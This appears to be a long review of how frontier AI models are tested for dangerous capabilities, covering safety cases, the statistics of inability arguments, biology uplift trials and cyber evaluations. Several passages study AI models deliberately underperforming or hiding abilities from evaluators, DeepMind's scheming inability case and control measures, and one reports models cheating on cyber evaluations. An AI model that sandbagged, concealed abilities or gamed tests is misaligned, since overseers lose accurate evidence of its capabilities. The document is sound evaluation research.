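In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to hacking. A developer starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model which cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one scenario, the model helps someone without technical training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. Capture-the-flag exercises serve as the proxy tasks, and the pass mark should reflect how novices and apprentices perform without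 the model. Goemans and colleagues count the tasks as adequate only if failing them implies that the scenario is of no concern. They admit that developers have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance, they rely on monitoring after release.

Even proxies that resemble the real task may predict it poorly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that researchers measure how similar tasks are and check that proxy results predict results on similar tasks before using them to predict results on less similar ones. Its example of strong prediction is a proxy that explains more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That would be useful for research but is a low standard for ruling out a catastrophe, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

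Developers can compensate for some of these weaknesses with a margin of safety. If a model also fails much easier versions of the task, a somewhat better prompt or tool is unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related practice, in which developers set the pass mark some distance below the dangerous level and measure that distance in computing power or months of progress. METR's template relies on wide margins for the same reason. Wide margins become harder to find as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument weak for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the abilities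 that developers would have to rule out to make the argument.

### Is the prerequisite really necessary?

An inability argument can be direct, based on tests of the dangerous task or something close to it, or indirect, based on tests of a skill that the task is thought to require. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) draws this distinction and gives the indirect example of arguing that a model cannot manipulate people because it is bad at planning or at understanding other minds. Indirect arguments are attractive for simple tests because planning can be tested without human participants, while realistic tests of manipulation need them. But they also depend on a claim about what manipulation requires, and the whole argument can fail if that claim is wrong.

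Google DeepMind published an indirect argument of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in. It used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities. If the harm does require both, the argument succeeds as long as the model lacks one of them.

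*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who spent about four months of combined working time on the case. They judged that the failed tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that Gemini lacked them in real use.

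The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released one faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither change had to be hidden to get past ordinary checks.

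CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues use to define severe harm. Both cases show that one approved change can cause large losses, but they were accidents, so they do not show that a hostile model could get a destructive change approved. A model that needs only one such change may not need the stealth of the most skilled humans. If so, Gemini's failures on the stealth tasks would not rule out this route to harm, even if they reflect a real lack of ability.

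*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses DeepMind's case and lists further objections to it. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than real use. The comparison with human performance was noisy and gave the opposite result on two of five tasks. Both inability claims also rested on the same method of proxy testing, so one flaw in the method could weaken both. Many of these objections would defeat a case based on inability alone, but they weaken the revised case less because it relies mainly on control measures such as restrictions and monitoring. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability part entirely. Clymer and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that developers would rely first on inability and then, as systems grew more capable, on control.

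### How much should one result change an estimate?

Passing or failing most tests changes the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, but doesn't prove it or rule it out. The size of the change depends on how often models with the capability pass and how often models without it pass. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose that one model in ten has a certain dangerous capability, and that 95% of the models that have it pass a simple test, as do 40% of those that lack it. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability, and 95 of these pass. Of the 900 that lack it, 360 pass. So 95 of the 455 models that pass have the capability, and a pass raises the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 21%. Only 5 of the 545 models that fail have it, so a fail lowers the probability to about 1%.

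Now suppose that the tester uses a poor prompt and only half of the capable models pass. Nothing else changes.

| Invented case | Capable models among those that pass | Capable models among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of capable models pass | 95 of 455 (21%) | 5 of 545 (1%) |
| 50% of capable models pass | 50 of 410 (12%) | 50 of 590 (8%) |

With the poor prompt, a fail only lowers the estimate from 10% to 8%. A fail looks the same with either prompt, so the developer cannot tell from the score whether the remaining probability is 1% or 8%. To find out, the developer would need to know how often capable models pass, ideally from testing models known to have the capability. For the most dangerous capabilities, there may be no such models, or none that anyone has recognised.

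In the first case, the fail is more informative than the pass about the dangerous capability. This is consistent with the asymmetry between them, because the pass still proves that the model can do the test task. The pass is weaker evidence of the dangerous capability because many harmless models can do the task too. The fail is informative only if models with the dangerous capability almost never fail.

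For any test, a result multiplies the odds of danger by the chance of that result from a capable model divided by its chance from an incapable one. In the example, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth. With the poor prompt, a fail multiplies them by 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. This is not far from 1, which would mean the result is no evidence at all.

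Kaur (2026) applies such ratios to red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an attack would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it would work on 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way. Published attack success rates usually leave out the comparison with safe models, so readers can't tell which kind of attack was used. Saturated benchmarks have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues note that many models score near the top of them.

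When harmful outputs are rare, even a long run of harmless answers is weak evidence of safety. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with a safer model that gives one in 2,000. After 520 harmless answers in a row, the odds that the tester has the more harmful model fall only to 0.77 times their starting value. It would take about 4,400 harmless answers to cut the odds by a factor of nine, as the single failed attack did.

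Kaur also argues that a clean record is sometimes stronger evidence than an observed failure. If one model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 200, a clean record over 520 prompts carries about 1.4 times the evidence of exactly one harmful answer in the same number of prompts. This is correct, but both results favour the safer model, because the more harmful one would be expected to produce about five harmful answers. The comparison also concerns how often a model causes harm, not whether it can. Kaur agrees that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence about whether a model can cause harm, while a clean record is almost none, however many prompts the tester used.

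### What no successes in *n* attempts rules out

Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the standard 95% upper limit on the success rate. After 30 failures the limit is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%.

A limit of 1% can still be too high. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in the next hundred. This is a serious ability if an attacker can easily make many attempts and recognise a success, as is often the case in hacking. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the same concern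 through medicine, engineering and safety certification.

The rule covers only the task as tested. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attempts will take place under the same conditions. 300 failures with the same bad prompt put a tight limit on the model's success rate with that prompt, but no limit on its rate with a better one. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how far apart the two rates can be. The limit doesn't apply to other tasks either, since a model that always fails one capture-the-flag exercise may solve the next. A tester who runs one attempt on each of 300 different exercises gets a limit on the average success rate for exercises of that kind, but the model could still solve a few such exercises easily.

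In the invented example, more attempts with the same poor prompt would make the developer more certain of the result, but the result would still be weak evidence about the capability.

### How testing can fall behind

A developer or government that tests one model after another also needs to know how far its estimate of danger may lag behind the actual danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this lag mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They order all tests on a single scale, *y*, by the severity of the danger each can detect. The estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound. A sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), gives the rate of detection at each level.

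If an AI system's true level of danger is *y*ₜ, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *ŷ* is

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all testing for dangers between the estimated level and the true level. The estimate can stay below the true level only if all of that testing misses, which becomes less likely as the total sensitivity grows. Tests for dangers above the true level always come back negative.

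Bova and colleagues simulated AI systems that become more dangerous by one unit per step, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. When each set's sensitivity was the same at every level of danger, the better set detected that a system had crossed the threshold after an average of 0.5 steps. The weaker set took an average of 1.5 steps and had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

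Next, they let sensitivity collapse above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. The better set now missed the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set about 40%. The weaker set's average delay fell to 1.27 steps, but this is not an improvement, because the average excludes the crossings it missed. When they moved the threshold up to where testing was already poor, both sets had more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing.

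When most of the effort went into testing above level 6, the tests badly underestimated the danger as systems approached the threshold, and detection came about one step later than when effort was spread evenly. With no tests around the threshold, the chance of noticing a crossing stayed at zero until systems reached the next group of tests.

In another simulation, competition between developers quickly reduced investment in new tests. The early spending kept estimates accurate for a while and even reduced their error. Once systems advanced beyond what the tests could measure, the error rose sharply just past the threshold, and the chance of ever detecting that systems had crossed it became very small. Bova and colleagues worry that the accurate early period could persuade people that they understood the danger. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier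 and tests for more severe dangers, and find that starting late requires more spending in less time.

These numbers are illustrative, and the authors do not claim to have measured how far real testing lags. Their model assumes that there are no false alarms, that all dangers fall on one scale, and that failing the harder tests reveals nothing about the chance of passing an easier one. The authors looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but concluded that they could not yet work out sensitivity rates from them.

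### Misuse and autonomous action

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about evaluations for misuse of existing models. Here evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. If evaluators try harder and have better tools than attackers, their failure to elicit a dangerous capability is real evidence that attackers would fail too. Unlike the public, evaluators may also be able to use a version without refusal training or train the model on dangerous tasks.

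The exception is fairly narrow, covering amateurs who use a model on the developer's own servers. Once attackers have downloaded or stolen the weights, they can do nearly everything the evaluators did, with much more time. A state may also have experts and private data that the evaluators lack. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's abilities, so even for misuse they were describing what testing could achieve in principle.

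Autonomous action is harder to test for than human misuse because the system might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit, so it is not enough for evaluators to elicit abilities better than human attackers can. The system might also deliberately underperform on the test. Further training can help evaluators reveal an ability when they have examples of success to train on, but they have no examples of an attack that nobody has thought of.

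Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises the second problem by comparing the distinctions that a model and its evaluator can draw. A wine examiner who cannot tell two vintages apart cannot discover whether a student can, and a student who can tell them apart is free to answer as though they were the same. But if the examiner can tell two wines apart and the student cannot, the student will eventually make a mistake. Similarly, a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can hide any finer ones, while a weaker model cannot hide its weakness from a sufficiently thorough test. Mahran proves that, without the model's cooperation, behavioural tests cannot establish that it is unable to draw a finer distinction than its evaluator. Pressing the model harder doesn't help if it can imitate a weaker one exactly, because the evaluator would see the same replies from both.

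The proof shows that concealment is possible, but not that any actual model is capable of it. Mahran assumes that the model can work out how its evaluator sees things and produce the right replies, and does not account for how difficult this would be. It is probably too difficult for a weak model, so GPT-2's failures are good evidence of what it cannot do, whether the worry is a criminal using it or GPT-2 acting alone. The claim that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability is therefore formally true, but too strong to guide how we assess every model. Concealment becomes a more serious concern as models become able to recognise a test and plan around it. It becomes a concern sooner for autonomous action than for misuse, where the user usually wants the model to perform well.

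Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can forecast dangerous abilities. Developers hope that a lesser "precursor" ability will appear first and give them time to prepare. METR's template relies on a similar hope when it allows months between evaluations. But the dangerous ability could follow the precursor sooner than expected, or appear at the same time.

This uncertainty is the same for both kinds of risk, but the consequences differ. If a developer finds an unexpected ability that criminals could misuse, it can still decide not to release the model, provided nobody has stolen it. A model that acts on its own could do harm during training or internal use, before the developer decides whether to release it.

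## What have simple tests shown about biological and chemical weapons risk?

Biology offers the best chance to check simple tests against what people can do with AI. Researchers have given AI models thousands of exam-style biology questions and have run trials in which novices attempted related work with and without AI. In 2025, they did both with some of the same models. One model outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the same written test, but novices who could use it in a laboratory were no more likely to finish a long series of tasks than novices without AI.

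### What the question sets ask

The broadest of the well-known question sets is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. They left out anything that experts judged sensitive and tested neighbouring or preliminary knowledge instead. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

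Li and colleagues also checked whether scores on the public questions reflect more dangerous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and two models got about the same share of these right as of the published ones. The shares remained similar after the researchers used training to remove hazardous knowledge, which cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, from 65.5% to 29.3%, little better than guessing. This is good evidence that WMDP measures the knowledge it is meant to, although it comes from only two models. Zephyr-7B's original score was already above the 65% limit in xAI's draft.

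ProtocolQA, the protocol-repair test on which human experts score 79%, is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of practical biology tasks that also covers literature searches, figures and databases. In 2024 FutureHouse, the start-up that made LAB-Bench, found that models were well below the level of a researcher with a PhD at this kind of troubleshooting. Only the humans could use tools, so the gap may have been smaller than it looked.

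The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to measuring the kind of advice a researcher might get from a colleague. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material and says the test does not measure hazard as such, since researchers use all of the techniques it covers every day for beneficial work.

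Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though each answered questions chosen to fit their own specialties. This is partly because the marking is strict. In the format most testers use, a question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get a six-statement question right about 22.5% of the time (0.78⁶). At 91%, they will get about 57% of such questions right, so a rise of 13 percentage points in correct judgments more than doubles the score.

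The experts' low score also reflects disagreement among virologists. A few virologists agreed on each official answer, and SecureBio suggests that leading models have learned the field's consensus from their training text better than any single expert has. On a few questions, models consistently gave a different answer from the official one. Some of those official answers may be wrong, in which case a perfect virologist would not score 100%.

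### How scores rose, and where they stopped

Language models improved very quickly at first. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. On the virology test, the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

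The newest figures for closed models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. *Section 2* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, gives an earlier score. Figures for models that anyone can download come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, in which the American developer Reflection AI compares its first model, Beam, with 12 others.

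| Model | Score on the virology test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | *Section 2* |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% (56% with Anthropic's older set-up) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% (59% with the older set-up) | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
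| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 56.4%, on text questions only | Reflection AI |

The test is effectively saturated because it no longer separates the best models, even though a score of 58% is far from the maximum. Four strong Claude models score between 55% and 59%. When Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, Opus 5 dropped four points and Mythos 5 gained three, which reversed their order. The test stopped being useful as a warning much earlier. Anthropic still treats the experts' average as the mark of notable ability, and models have been above that level for more than two years.

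The open-weight scores matter more for risk than another point or two for the top-scoring models, because people can already download models with whatever ability the virology test measures. On the text-only questions, which are only part of the test, Beam scored 52%, while experts averaged 21.1%, about the same as on the whole test. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers, so the scores may understate these models' knowledge. It also gave the 13 models a separate set of high-risk requests that they should refuse, and ten of the models refused 36% or less.

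Test makers have responded with new question sets, and models have outscored experts on these too. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. The median expert scored below 31%, while the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61%. The top five models were within one point of each other. World-Class Biology, which requires written explanations, leaves models more room to improve. Biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14% on it, and the best of the 13 models scored 47.9%. *LABBench2* (2026) describes parts of the original LAB-Bench as nearly saturated and replaces it with more than 1,900 harder tasks.

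Harder tests can be difficult to mark accurately. Anthropic plans to stop reporting one automated test of biological design because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the design would work. The marking rejects some approaches that might succeed and accepts others that would fail. Question sets with an answer key avoid this problem, but only because they set less demanding tasks.

### Trials marked on written work

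A model's test score doesn't measure how much the model would help a person. In one of the first trials to measure this, published in 2024, OpenAI had 50 experts and 50 students complete written tasks. Some had only the web, and others also had GPT-4. Experts marked the answers out of ten, and OpenAI treated a mark of 8 as a sign of increased concern. Its researchers admitted that this threshold was fairly arbitrary and that marks depended heavily on who gave them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past trials, describes the uplift from GPT-4 as at most mild and not statistically significant.

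Later models helped more. In a 2025 Anthropic trial included in the same comparison, the uplift ratios were 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra protections, which it described as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with only eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

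The UK's AI Security Institute, in a study that CSIS cites, found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. The difference in success rates depends on how well the internet group did. If 5% of that group had succeeded, about 20% of the AI group would have, and if half had succeeded, about 82% would have. CSIS points out that the participants only wrote protocols and did not carry them out.

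The most detailed study of this kind is by Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten had no scientific background and worked through the written question sets, alternating between access to AI and access to only the web. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task, either with AI or with only the web.

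Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on the human pathogen test, but not on a test of general molecular biology. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer.

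These results show that an untrained person can get expert-level answers from a model despite its safeguards. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with refusals. But the study cannot show whether the answers would be useful, because it again measured only scores on a question set. A novice who only copied a good model's answers would have shown a large uplift. On several tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%.

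One of the eight task sets showed no benefit from AI. In a long virology design exercise, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have provided much of the help that novices got from AI in the other task sets. If so, AI helped mainly by finding and explaining published knowledge, which is valuable to a novice but less so to anyone who already has the right paper. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

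Companies have continued to run their own trials. In Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview (summarised in *Section 2*), average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without the model to 0.68 for the best-performing set-up. But a plan can earn most of the available marks and still fail at several points, and the plans people wrote with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

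Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

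The trial is too weak to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material help. Every participant had an AI model, so there was no comparison group without one. The average also matters less here than the rare person who does well, and one strong result among ten users is compatible with a true rate of strong results anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### The laboratory trial

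The largest public trial of hands-on work took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with safety filters off. Participants in both groups had a four-hour lesson in using AI beforehand.

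Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or other training. They had to work out what to do and which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

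The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. This one-person difference provides no evidence of an effect in either direction.

The other results slightly favour the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Using a model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker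 evidence than the main result.

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended because fewer participants completed the core tasks than expected. The designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them, while a separate panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could easily have missed a fairly large benefit from AI.

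### Why did the written and physical results diverge?

Low statistical power may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A fourfold increase in the odds, like the one on the written tests, would have had a good chance of showing up in the laboratory.

The usual explanation is tacit skill, which people pick up by watching and practising. Some evidence supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like better than a paragraph can. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

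The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. People struggled much more with analysing genetic sequences and choosing matching materials, a task the models often got wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. So the models' errors provided some of the protection against misuse in this trial, and developers are working to remove those errors.

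Novices also had trouble knowing what to ask. Experts write the virology test's questions in technical language and include all the details that matter, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice those details first. About two thirds of the original test questions include an image, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Novices may also fail to recognise a bad answer. In 2026, Anthropic's red-teamers saw that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests for this reason that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices.

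People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, so prompting skill does not fully explain the results.

The trial tested access to materials less than any other obstacle. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, all of which someone acting alone would have to obtain. The trial's completion rates therefore overstate how many novices could manage the whole process.

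### What the result excludes for later models

Even for the models of mid-2025, the trial rules out only large effects. The 95% range for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. For a rate of 6.6%, that is a range from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with added tools.

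The trial rules out much less for the models of late 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and the virology score of leading models has since risen from about 44% to nearly 60%. That rise does not show that a new trial would have a different result, since a high score in 2025 did not lead to laboratory success. But newer and more specialised systems less often make errors like the sequence errors that held participants back. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

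For now, the evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from written plans and expert opinion. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic also asked specialists to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them develop a dangerous scenario. The median rating in biology was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No one gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

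In a separate defensive exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small, but it suggests that AI can help a trained scientist work outside their own field. The laboratory trial did not test this, because its participants were novices.

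Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, though it acknowledges that this is hard to be sure of. It judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. The virology score is only weak evidence for the first judgment, because models have scored above the expert level since 2024.

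There is much less evidence on chemistry, as the trials described here all concern biology. Three chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, the ratings are weak evidence about the model.

### Righetti's argument for a harder test

In August 2024 Luca Righetti, who later became a senior author of the laboratory trial, described how this kind of evidence tends to disappoint. A company learns that its model scores in the top 1% of entrants to a biology olympiad, but sceptics answer that it is only repeating facts anyone could look up. Experts then write questions that a search engine cannot answer. The model does as well as PhD students who spend an hour on each, but the sceptics say that making something in a laboratory takes more than knowledge. If a later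 model can troubleshoot protocols, they will say that a layperson would not know what to ask. Even a successful laboratory trial would leave room for credible objections.

Each passed test therefore leads to a harder one. Righetti noticed that the tests are reassuring when a model fails, but a pass doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. He worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify costly measures, such as pausing development or securing a model's weights. If the models were dangerous by then, no test would be ready to show it convincingly.

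Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would convince people. In his "gold standard" trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, about three months and a secure space equipped like a garage laboratory, with a large reward for success. Participants would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves, although an expert could supervise for safety and a trusted team could take over the most sensitive steps. Righetti thought that if AI passed such a test, experts and officials might agree that companies should bear large costs to control the risk.

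Righetti's forecast was right about the question sets but only partly right about the response. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof of it. A company using that standard can act on much weaker evidence than Righetti's sceptics demanded. However, the protections were narrow and cost far less than a pause would have.

The 2025 laboratory trial is the closest so far to Righetti's proposal, but it did not settle the matter either. It was shorter than he proposed, supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks. Righetti had asked beforehand whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. The success rate was about 5% in both groups, and nobody had agreed in advance how to respond to such a result. A gold-standard trial would need a realistic design, enough participants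 to measure a small effect, and an agreed threshold for action.

One reader of Righetti's argument objected to relying on a single decisive trial and preferred several levels of test, each matched to a different degree of danger. A company could then respond in proportion, adding modest safeguards after a worrying result on a written test and stronger ones after a worrying result on a physical test. People would still disagree about what each level means, but each disagreement would matter less.

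The same reader thought that lack of practical skill was very weak protection. Righetti had said that basic laboratory skills often take months to learn from experienced scientists. The reader had learned some of them as a high-school intern, and pointed out that many people have worked in a laboratory or could teach someone who has not. If many people can each make several attempts, a low success rate offers little protection. The laboratory trial partly supports this argument, since most participants learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But very few completed the core tasks, even with the materials supplied, which supports Righetti's view.

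Another objection was that both groups, with and without AI, might do well in a gold-standard trial. The reply was that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on models would do little to reduce the risk because AI would not be making the difference. This is right about the model in the trial but would not hold for a later model that raised the success rate further. Such an increase would be harder to detect if the group without AI already had a high success rate.

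## What have simple tests shown about cyberattack and autonomous action?

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology because all of it happens on computers. Researchers had to put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks to learn what high biology scores meant in practice. To test hacking, they can give a model a working network, let it attack, and have a program check whether the attack succeeded. Scores on such tests have risen very fast. In July 2026, models attacked real organisations while being tested.

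### How testers build and score short cyber tasks

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, explains why the institute makes heavy use of capture-the-flag challenges. The "flag" is typically a short string of characters somewhere in a target computer system, and a model that finds it passes. No expert has to read the transcript to mark the attempt, so a tester can run many attempts and compare models on identical tasks. Open-ended written answers take more work to mark, because AISI has a second language model mark them against a rubric written by experts and then has to check the results against human experts' marks.

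The flag proves that the model reached the hidden information, but not how. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets round the intended problem receives full marks for a skill it may not have. Low marks can mislead too. AISI found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a model that fails in one area may still be a great help in another.

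Scores on small exercises also go out of date quickly. In 2024, better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%. Two years later, evaluators were building simulated companies because single exercises had become too easy for the best models.

### From single flags to whole networks

In 2026 AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. The doubling time had shortened, and recent models were above the earlier trend. Task length grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, and sixteenfold if it doubles every three. At either rate, a developer's models could reach a threshold within a year even if it was set well above the current model. However, AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, so the trend may not hold for hacking in general.

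AISI found that two recent models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay the spread of its hacking ability by only about half a year.

AISI's harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then made harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security.

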